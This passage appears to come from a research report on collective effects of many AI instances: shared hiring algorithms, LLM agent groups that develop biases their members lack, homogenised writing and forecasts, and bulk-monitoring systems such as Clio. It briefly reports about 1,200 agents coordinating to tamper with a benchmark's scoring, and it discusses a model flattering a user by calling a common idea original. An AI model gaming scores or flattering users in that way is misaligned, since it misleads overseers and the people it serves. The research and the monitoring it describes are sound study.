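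A shared ranking can also change who is left without a job. Peng and Garg simulated 1,000 applicants competing for 500 openings at 25 firms. When each firm independently made a noisy estimate of every applicant, almost all the jobs went to the best 500, because a strong applicant whom one firm underrated usually impressed another. When all the firms used one equally noisy estimate, some strong applicants got no job and weaker ones took their places.

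However, the successful applicants did better under the shared estimate. Anyone good enough for one firm was good enough for all of them, so everyone who got a job got their first choice. Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off when they fixed the number of jobs in their simulation. Applicants who found work got the jobs they liked best, on average, when every firm used the same language model.

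A shared model also made applying widely less useful. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. In the pymetrics simulation, too, each extra application helped less than it would have if decisions had been independent. This limits the advantage of people with time and money to spare, but it also makes things harder for people who keep applying because nobody has hired them.

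### Which objections the records support

Critics also fear that monoculture will shut out whole racial or social groups, since it may seem much more likely that one algorithm is biased against a group than that 90 different ones all are. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can also leave people without a job, even people whom none of them ranks last. If each firm has one job and a different favourite, a person whom every firm ranks second gets no job. They describe some assumptions under which a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a group and others under which separate algorithms are, and they see no reason to think either set is more realistic.

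The pymetrics data show that one vendor's models disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants at many employers, but not that separate systems would have done better. Kline and colleagues studied employers that used a mix of hiring methods and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.62% from the pymetrics data, because they used a different test and fictitious applicants, but it suggests that employers may also discriminate when they don't share a vendor.

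Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single algorithm makes all the decisions. The records partly support this. Researchers could test hundreds of models on the same people, which would be impossible with hundreds of recruiters. But they could do this only because pymetrics chose to give them access, and the company's own pooled figures had looked fine.

Hedden and Raghavan respond to the objection that monoculture prevents people from learning from a rejection and doing better next time, especially if a central platform scores them once and sends the result to everyone. They call this a caricature and argue that a sensible algorithm would respond to things people can change, such as their education. pymetrics came fairly close to the caricature, because for 330 days after people played the games, gaining a qualification or practising for interviews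 would not change the results that every pymetrics client would use. They could still apply for a position whose model weighed those results differently, but they had no way of knowing which one that was.

Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. They agree that several independent algorithms will usually find better candidates than one algorithm of the same quality. They propose combining the separate algorithms into one that averages their scores. In their simulations, firms that shared this combined algorithm hired slightly better people than firms with separate algorithms, and clearly better people than firms that shared an ordinary one. They doubt it would be easy to build, since someone would have to pay for all the separate assessments. It would also work less well if the separate algorithms made the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues' language models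 often did.

They find the objection about exploration perhaps the most compelling. An employer that always hires the people its algorithm ranks highest never finds out whether the algorithm underrated someone it turned away. When every employer uses the same algorithm, nobody else is likely to discover the mistake either. In one simulation, firms hired repeatedly from 100 candidates and learned from the results. Firms that started with different information were better at identifying the best candidates than firms that all started with the same information. Pooling all the initial information removed most of the disadvantage.

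The pymetrics records can't settle this because they don't show how rejected applicants would have performed. The way pymetrics trained its models gives some cause for concern, though, because the examples of success were people the employer had already hired. Bana told Smith that employers should let a random selection of applicants through the first stage, whatever the algorithm recommends, and see how they perform.

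## Groups of models that form a bias their members lack

The algorithms that screened job applicants for pymetrics rejected the same people without interacting, because they were alike and used the same game results. When agents interact, a group can settle on a choice that none of its members favoured beforehand. A developer could test one copy thoroughly, correctly find that it has no preference, and still be surprised by what a thousand copies do together. The clearest evidence comes from a laboratory exercise called the naming game.

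### How a group settles on a name

In the naming game, members of a group come to agree on a name even though they interact only in pairs and nobody is in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. A program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees its partner's choice.

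An agent's prompt contains its last five rounds and an instruction to maximize its own points. It describes a game with one partner, "Player 2", and doesn't mention a group. No agent earns extra points if the whole group agrees.

Suppose four agents can each choose the name Q or M. In the first round, agents 1 and 2 are paired and both choose M. Agent 3 also chooses M, but its partner, agent 4, chooses Q. The models in the experiment nearly always repeated a name that had just matched, and nearly always switched after a first mismatch. Agents 1, 2 and 4 will therefore choose M next, and agent 3 will choose Q.

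In the second round, agents 2 and 4 match on M, while agents 1 and 3 meet and mismatch. Agent 1 remembers a success with M as well as a failure, so it may stay with M while agent 3 switches to it. All four agents then choose M, so every later round is a match and none has a reason to change. If agents 1 and 3 had both switched, they would have traded names, and the group would still have had three agents on M and one on Q. With different luck, the group could have settled on Q in the same way. In the standard mathematical model of the game, where agents have no favourites, the group is equally likely to settle on any name.

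### No preference alone, a preference together

Flint Ashery and colleagues found that groups of language models can develop a bias that their members don't have individually. Most of the groups had 24 agents, all running the same model. The study used older models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

All four models formed conventions. For three of the models, groups choosing from ten letters agreed within about 360 pairings. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement. Sometimes a group's choice reflected a preference its members already had. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, they strongly favoured A from the start, and every group settled on A.

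When the choice was between Q and M, however, no model showed a statistically significant preference on its own. The researchers tested this by asking each model for its first choice thousands of times, with no earlier rounds in its memory. They then ran 40 groups of each model.

| Model | First choices for M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
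| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Claude's result is weak evidence by itself, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The Llama models' results can't plausibly be due to chance.

A test with no significant result doesn't prove that an individual model has no preference. Even 10,000 trials can miss a preference of less than one percentage point, and in the mathematical model a group can turn a small individual preference into a near-certain outcome. Such a preference might explain the result for Llama 3.1, which chose M slightly more than half the time. It doesn't explain the result for Llama 3, whose first choices leaned slightly towards Q even though all 40 groups settled on M.

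### How small asymmetries add up

The bias comes from how agents react to their histories. If a model treated the two letters alike and chose M 70% of the time after some history, it would choose M 30% of the time after the same history with the letters swapped, so the two figures would add up to 100%. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured Llama 3.1's choices in the third round, after the eight most likely histories. The table pairs each history with its letter-swapped version.

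| First two rounds | Then chooses M | Chooses M after the mirror image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q against M, then M against Q | 54.9% | 84.8% | 139.7% |
| Q with Q, then Q against M | 93.6% | 15.9% | 109.5% |
| Q against M, then M with M | 100.0% | 0.4% | 100.4% |
| Q with Q, then Q with Q | 1.1% | 99.9% | 101.0% |

Llama 3.1 agents show almost no bias toward either letter when their latest round was a match. Nearly four-fifths of the bias comes from agents that have mismatched twice. These agents have tried both letters without success, so their history gives them little reason to prefer either.

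On average, the model chose M 50.8% of the time in the first round, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. After that, the lean toward M reinforces itself, because as more agents choose M, those that choose M match more often and repeat it, while those that choose Q mismatch more often and switch.

Groups of models seem able to form a bias their members lack even when the models haven't been trained to be helpful assistants. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training chose almost evenly between two random strings in the first round, but picked one of them 63% of the time in the second round.

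### What changes with the size of the group

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined larger groups and newer models, though those models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) are no longer recent either. They use "collective misalignment" to mean that a group's outcome diverges from its members' individual preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. They take no position on which word a group should adopt.

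Querying a model for every choice in a group of thousands would cost too much. But with two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent has only a limited number of possible histories. Each round has four possible outcomes, because the agent and its partner each choose one of two words, so the number of histories is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every one of these histories. They then simulated groups whose agents chose words with those probabilities.

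The experiments used eleven pairs of words from a test for social stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman". In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified individual agents' preferences. GPT-4o and Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups favoured "Mexican" more strongly. Interaction could also create a preference. Agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups tended to settle on "African". Interaction could also reverse a preference. In one case, agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but their groups tended to settle on "gay".

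These results largely rule out the sceptic's explanation that groups only amplify small preferences the test missed. Flint and colleagues read each model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from a sample, and called a model neutral only if its first choice was less than one percentage point from an even split. Amplifying a missed preference also couldn't explain a reversal. The direction of a group's bias is hard to predict from its members' first choices alone. The four models had nearly identical first preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

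Larger groups were more predictable. The share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" rose from 59.9% with three agents to 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group early luck mostly cancels out and the tilt in the agents' reactions decides it. If 1,000 agents chose independently at even odds, the share choosing one word would typically vary by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 16 points for ten agents. A tilt of six points, like Llama 3.1's in the third round, would therefore be hard to see among ten agents but easy to see among 1,000.

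The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A small trial can be a poor guide to a large deployment. Of 20 groups of three GPT-4o agents, about 12 would settle on "African" on average, which is easy to mistake for chance. Other small trials would suggest the wrong outcome. Llama's preference for "straight" gave way to "gay" only in groups of six or more. For two other word pairs, small groups of Llama agents reached agreement but large ones never did.

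### Overturning a settled name

A few committed agents can change a group's choice after it has settled. Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups in which every agent remembered only one letter and added agents that always chose the other letter. Below a critical number, the committed agents caused only some mismatches, but above it the whole group switched to their letter.

The number of committed agents needed to change a group's letter depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. One committed agent among 48 was enough to move Llama 3 from Q to M, but moving it from M to Q took six. Claude groups needed five of 24 in either direction. Llama 2 groups gave up M only when 16 of the 24 agents, a majority, were committed to Q. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. In a well-known experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

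The critical share also depends on how many partners the committed agents have. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the recorded probabilities to simulate groups of 10,000 agents, in which a few agents had many partners and most had only a handful. The typical critical share was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random, 35% when they had the fewest partners, and about 3% when they had the most.

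An agent that switched could honestly explain that its recent partners had all used the other name. It would have no reason to suspect an attack, because nobody had tampered with it or sent it a suspicious message. A committed agent, if honest, might admit that it never changes its choice, but an overseer would have to find that agent among thousands and think to ask it.

### What a fresh instance can truthfully say

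If a copy of Llama 3.1 with no earlier rounds in its context reported no preference between Q and M, the report would be accurate and repeated tests would support it, but it would not predict how groups of copies behave. In Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, by contrast, running one prompt many times was enough to find the crowding.

An instance might not know that it belongs to a group. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known result. They showed 14 models the rules, and most recognised a coordination game. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population. Every answer was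 "a single player", which was a reasonable reading of the prompt but wrong.

Barrie and Törnberg's objection is a good reason to doubt that the models invented the idea of a convention themselves. It is weaker against the collective bias, because an agent can know that players usually end up agreeing without knowing which letter they will agree on.

To see how such a bias could do harm, suppose that agents for 1,000 companies arrange deliveries in pairs, choosing between two equally good couriers, and that each pair saves money by using the same one. The developer asks fresh instances to choose a courier 10,000 times, finds an even split and concludes that the model is fair. A month later, every agent uses the same courier and the other has lost all its business. Each agent can truthfully say that it chose that courier because its last five partners used it.

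Pooled records would show that all the agents had converged, but not that the model was biased. Some courier was likely to win even if the agents were even-handed, just as one letter wins in every successful naming game. The bias shows only when many separate groups start afresh and keep choosing the same winner. The courier that lost would have evidence from only one real market, so someone would have to rerun the process in a simulation to check for bias.

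### Could probing one model have revealed it?

One could object that the bias was in each copy all along, because every agent followed the same uneven rule for turning histories into choices. A developer could have found the bias without running a group, by testing one model on many histories instead of only an empty one.

Flint and colleagues' work largely supports this reply. The only information their simulations used about a model was its recorded probability of each choice after each of the 1,365 histories. The 2025 preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* compares some of these probabilities with Phi-4's answers, sampled 1,000 times for each of 64 histories. Only four of the 64 differed significantly, about as many as would be expected by chance. Simulated groups also closely matched groups of live agents.

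For very large groups, the researchers did not even need to simulate individual agents. Let x_k be the share of agents with history k, and let P_k(i, j) be the chance that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. Then

rate of change of x_k = (sum over all i and j of x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j)) − x_k.

The sum counts agents arriving at history k, and the last term counts those leaving it as they play another round. Solving these equations shows where the group will end up. For most models and word pairs, either the group is stable only when it agrees on the winning word, or it is stable when it agrees on either word but drifts to the winning word if it starts with empty memories.

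*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that when repeated runs can no longer produce a different convention, the regularity is not really a norm. On that view, the group isn't choosing anything, because its size and the model's rule already determine the result.

However, to find the bias this way, a developer has to work out, besides probing the model, which histories will occur and how often, and that depends on what the other agents do. A developer who stopped at Llama 3.1's second round would have seen a slight lean towards Q and predicted the wrong winner.

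The winning word can also depend on which agents meet. Passaro and colleagues tested the same recorded probabilities on different networks, so changing the network did not change the rule each copy followed. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In groups of 10,000 where any two agents could meet, "she" always beat "he", but when each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 95% of the time.

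Calling the group's bias latent knowledge would therefore be misleading. An agent chooses a letter based on its own five rounds and doesn't need to represent where the group is heading. A solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) might reveal why an agent that has mismatched twice leans towards M. To learn what 1,000 agents will do, an overseer would still have to combine how the model responds to many histories with facts about the group. A capable instance with the right tools could do that calculation itself, but it wouldn't have known the answer beforehand.

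Listing every history also soon becomes impractical. With ten names instead of two, an agent that remembers five rounds has about ten billion possible histories. If agents can write sentences to each other, there is no practical way to list them all.

### From letters to real decisions

A naming game is unlike most deployed uses of AI. Its agents have no clients with different needs and no reason to prefer one name on its merits, and they usually exchange nothing but names. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that their members lacked, and these still grew stronger with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version. They also note that all the agents in a group ran the same model, and that a model's preferences might change in a more realistic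 task.

The format of an agent's persona description can also affect whether a group forms a convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested a ten-name version with twelve small models, ten of which usually formed conventions. Groups of Phi-3 agents agreed in 90% of runs when each agent's persona was written as a sentence, but in none when the same description was written as a table.

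Groups of at least five models agreed from the first pairings, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in a different order, these groups took longer but still settled on a common name. Bin Tareaf attributes this to a preference the copies already shared. A test of one copy might have revealed such a preference, so an overseer shouldn't assume that every bias in a group comes from interaction.

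Large groups of communicating agents also exist outside such games. Passaro and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 while working together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. They cite these as examples of agents interacting at scale, not as evidence of collective bias. To look for collective bias in these groups, researchers would need to run the same population many times from the same starting point.

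## Writing, research and forecasts that grow more alike

Copies of a model that help people write can together make writing less varied, even though they don't influence one another as agents in a naming game do, or affect each other through prices as traders do. Nobody can detect this loss by reading a single text, because variety is a property of a set of texts. If a thousand couples ask for help with a wedding speech and each gets a good one built around the same joke, every couple may be happy, and only someone who goes to many weddings will notice the repetition.

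### Measuring how alike texts are

To compare texts, researchers usually use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists, a and b, is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b),

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little to do with each other.

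Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three stories have the lists (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0), each with a length of 5. The first two have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The first and third score 0.60, the second and third score 0.80, and the average is 0.79. If the third writer takes advice that moves the story to (4, 3), the average rises to 0.97. The new story may be better, but nothing in it shows that the set has become less varied.

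### Better stories that resemble each other

An early experiment found that ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but also more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some wrote unaided, while others could request either one three-sentence idea from GPT-4 or up to five. The software sent GPT-4 the same prompt for everyone with the same topic. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

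Readers rated stories as 5.4% more novel when writers could get one idea from an AI and 8.1% more novel when they could get five. Ratings of usefulness, which covered whether a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also compared each story with the average of all the others written under the same conditions. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 points with five. Both increases were small but larger than chance would explain. Scores for the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

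Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories. Readers in the experiment could not have noticed the narrowing, because each read only six stories, drawn from all three groups. They rated the AI-assisted stories higher for novelty. Those ratings might be lower if every writer used AI, since readers would then meet the same ideas more often, but the experiment can't show whether they would be.

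### One river, many models

People who use different models may still get similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests were based on what people had asked a chatbot. In 79% of cases, the answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Those two models come from the same company, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also shared several phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

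These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too low, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that even pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. This is about the same as the lowest average similarities between models.

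Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of all pairs scored that high.

Counting ideas gives a clearer picture than similarity scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. They summarized the spread as an effective number of ideas,

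exp(−sum of p × ln p),

where p is each idea's share. Four equally common ideas give 4, but if one has 85% and the other three have 5% each, the result is only 1.8. Among answers that offered a single metaphor for time, it was 1.86. Time was an unusually narrow topic, however, one of the least varied of the twelve they tried.

The debate lacks an independence baseline, which here would be how often people writing on their own choose the same idea. People might also choose the river most of the time, since it is an ancient metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small survey to find out, but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. If they were right, the baseline is already becoming hard to measure.

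### Asking for a less common idea

Suppose a writing competition chooses time as its theme, and 1,000 entrants ask a model for a metaphor in the same week. At the rate Schaeffer and colleagues measured, about 800 would get a river. An honest instance could help an entrant who wants to stand out by saying that the river is a very common choice and that others who ask the same question would probably get it too. If the model has this information but flatters the entrant by calling the metaphor original, a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would help.

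The instance could not know how many other entrants copies had suggested a river to that week, or how many had used it. The developer could count the suggestions in its logs but wouldn't know which ones ended up in finished entries. The judges would have the entries but not the conversations behind them.

Models can act on some of what they know about common answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five reworded prompts. In one, they told each model to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. In another, they gave it the role of a poet known for startling images. All five increased the measured variety. With the strongest ones, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that had a classifiable idea. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not check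 whether the answers were still as good.

If all copies get the same instruction to avoid the obvious choice, they may all pick the same alternative, as nearly all the agents did in Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment. Giving copies different instructions avoids this problem.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tested whether personas make AI story ideas more varied. They first sent Doshi and Hauser's prompt about another planet to GPT-4 thirty times, and the plots had an average similarity of 91.0 out of 100. They then invented ten personas with different backgrounds, tastes and ways of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each of them. Average similarity was 87.4 between plots from the same persona and 82.9 between plots from different personas. The stories people wrote with help from these plots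 were collectively as varied as stories written without AI, and perhaps more varied when the writers saw only one plot.

The personas may not account for all of the added variety. Wan and Kalman also used a newer model and asked for each persona's plots in a single list, so the model had the earlier plots as input when it wrote the next one. The thirty plots in the comparison came from separate runs with no access to one another. To isolate the effect of the personas, someone would have to request every plot separately. Even so, the experiment supports their main claim that the loss of variety in Doshi and Hauser's study came partly from giving everyone ideas from the same prompt. A company could vary the prompts without asking users to do anything.

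### Scientists who gain while their topics narrow

For their 2026 *Nature* article, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

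Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it went on to lead a research project 1.37 years sooner. As a group, however, the AI papers covered less ground. To measure this, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which acts as its position on a map of topics. The "knowledge extent" of a set of papers is the distance from their average position, c, to the paper furthest from it:

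knowledge extent = largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same field. The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers.

This measure depends heavily on the most unusual paper in a sample. If five papers sit at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on a line, their average is 4 and their extent is 6. Without the last paper, the extent is only 1.5. The AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, which accounts for how evenly papers are spread across topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that they built less on each other's work.

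The comparison shows that papers using AI are more alike than other papers, but it can't establish the article's claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied. Science lost some variety if scientists dropped unusual topics in order to use AI, but not if AI let them write extra papers on popular topics while everyone else carried on as before. It is also unclear whether AI caused the gains for individual scientists, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may have adopted it sooner. Hao and colleagues found that the gains remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

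The study also mainly covers older AI methods, such as programs that classify images, rather than chatbots, and its results for the years since 2023 are preliminary. The most likely cause of the concentration is that these older methods need a lot of data, so they draw scientists towards topics that have it. Unlike an image classifier, a language model that helps choose research topics could search published papers and find that a topic is crowded. But the search wouldn't show how many other instances had recommended the same gap in the literature that month.

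Other large studies have found mixed results. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million scholarly works and also found AI-based research concentrated in a few topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top 10% for new combinations of existing knowledge. These findings are compatible, because a hundred papers that apply a new technique to the same kind of medical scan may each look original beside the older literature and still look much like each other. The stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment followed the same pattern.

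### Forecasts that err together

Combined forecasts benefit from variety because independent errors partly cancel. Language models often give the same wrong answers to test questions, and Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in their predictions. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula that Begin and colleagues used for trading agents, the three models are together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

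That correlation overstates how many mistakes the models share. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answer 50% to everything will have perfectly correlated errors, even if 50% was the best anyone could do. Spiro notes that the correlation between individual people is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not these questions. The models' average forecasts are better evidence of a shared mistake, since all three overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

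Spiro then looked for signs that such errors had spread to people. The test used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Metaculus's combined human forecasts did move towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts should when news comes in. To separate the two, Spiro fitted the equation

change = constant + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast).

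The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the models' forecast was ten percentage points above the earlier human one, people moved towards it by about 0.2 points.

This is weak evidence that people are unaffected. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The later human forecasts date from around February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and before any of the three models in the study existed. Metaculus also attracts skilled forecasters, who had less reason than most people to defer to a chatbot. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the models.

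The models may instead have learned these biases from human writing, since people on Metaculus were already most overconfident about roughly the same subjects before ChatGPT. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT's release, but the comparison covered only five subject categories, so neither result is firm. If the models did learn the biases from people, a forecaster who asks one for a second opinion may get back a common human mistake that looks like independent confirmation.

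An honest instance could warn the forecaster that other leading models would probably give a similar answer, but it would not know how many people forecasting the same question had already asked one. That number is likely to grow, because the gap in accuracy between models and human forecasters has narrowed since Spiro's test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026, leading models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's combined human forecast. In a Metaculus tournament that spring, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A forecaster who copies such a model will usually improve on their own guess, but the combined forecast then contains one fewer independent opinion.

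## Measuring many instances together

A forecast copied from a model's answer looks like an independent opinion. To detect the copying, someone would have to compare many forecasts with the answers the model gave many people. AI companies have the conversations needed for this comparison, and since 2024 some have built systems for studying conversations in bulk.

### Sorting conversations into groups

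*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm then group conversations with similar answers. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a short summary. Finally, Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings for analysts to browse.

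Analysts who use Clio for research see only groups of conversations. Clio instructs its models to leave out private information, discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and uses another model to remove any summary that still contains private details. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

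In one large group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, and an honest instance could only have reported that it was suggesting keywords. When staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and banned it. The version used for safety investigations like this one gives users less privacy than the research version, because Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts.

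Clio might also detect harm that, unlike the spam, nobody planned, such as 50,000 copies selling the same share. If Anthropic sampled 250,000 of 100 million conversations from the period under study, the sample would include about 125 of the 50,000 selling instances, perhaps enough to form a group. But Tamkin and colleagues point out that Clio analyses only conversations, not their effects, so an analyst would need market data to learn how far the price fell. They also warn that Clio can miss rare behaviour and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

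### Systems since Clio

In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design their own studies with Clio, which it has renamed "Anthropic Insights". Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic found the process slow and costly, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a researcher asks for each user's attitude to running, and Claude supplies one even when the user only wanted book recommendations, perhaps concluding that the user prefers to sit still. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, the results will also overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic discarded every answer to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected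 a fault of this kind. Since one model answers the question for every conversation, a badly worded question can produce the same mistake thousands of times, and the mistakes don't cancel out.

The pilot left out Anthropic's business customers and everyone who uses Claude through its developer interface, probably the two groups most likely to run trading or hiring agents. Anthropic's safety investigations cover some developer traffic, but not customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data. Anthropic published the pilot's results in August, too late to stop a fast-moving harm.

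Other systems analyse what agents do. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a security company's tool that sorts the individual steps of agents' runs. The tool is meant to find problems such as an unnecessary step repeated across thousands of runs, but it can't yet handle systems in which several agents work together. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), checks that compared runs with one another raised alerts on 41% of 220 runs in a synthetic test. These checks found that the system had extracted data more completely in some runs than in others, which a check on a single run would miss because it has no other runs to compare.

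Google's counterpart to Clio is Urania, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues built to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy (*Urania*, 2025). *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that Google has since used Urania to study requests for AI-generated images that its analysts were not allowed to view. *SHIP* (2026) compares several systems with the same kind of guarantee.

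Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that private information can leak through layers of informal protection like Clio's, and they argue that only formal guarantees are enough. An outside audit of the data from Anthropic's pilot identified no users, but Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

### Adding up secret numbers

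Each of these systems works on one company's records. If 400 investors use several brokers, no broker can see the total sales, and none wants to show its clients' orders to its rivals. Secure aggregation lets the brokers calculate the total without revealing their own figures.

Suppose brokers A, B and C have sold 120, 200 and 80 shares. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, which one broker adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. A and B pick 417, A and C pick 260, and B and C pick 905. The arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, as a clock does at 12.

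| Broker | Secret figure | Calculation | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 120 + 417 + 260 | 797 |
| B | 200 | 200 − 417 + 905 | 688 |
| C | 80 | 80 − 260 − 905 | 915 |

The published figures add up to 2,400, which wraps round to 400, the true total. Each random number was added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. No one can work out A's sales from its published 797 alone, because the random numbers could have turned any sales figure into 797.

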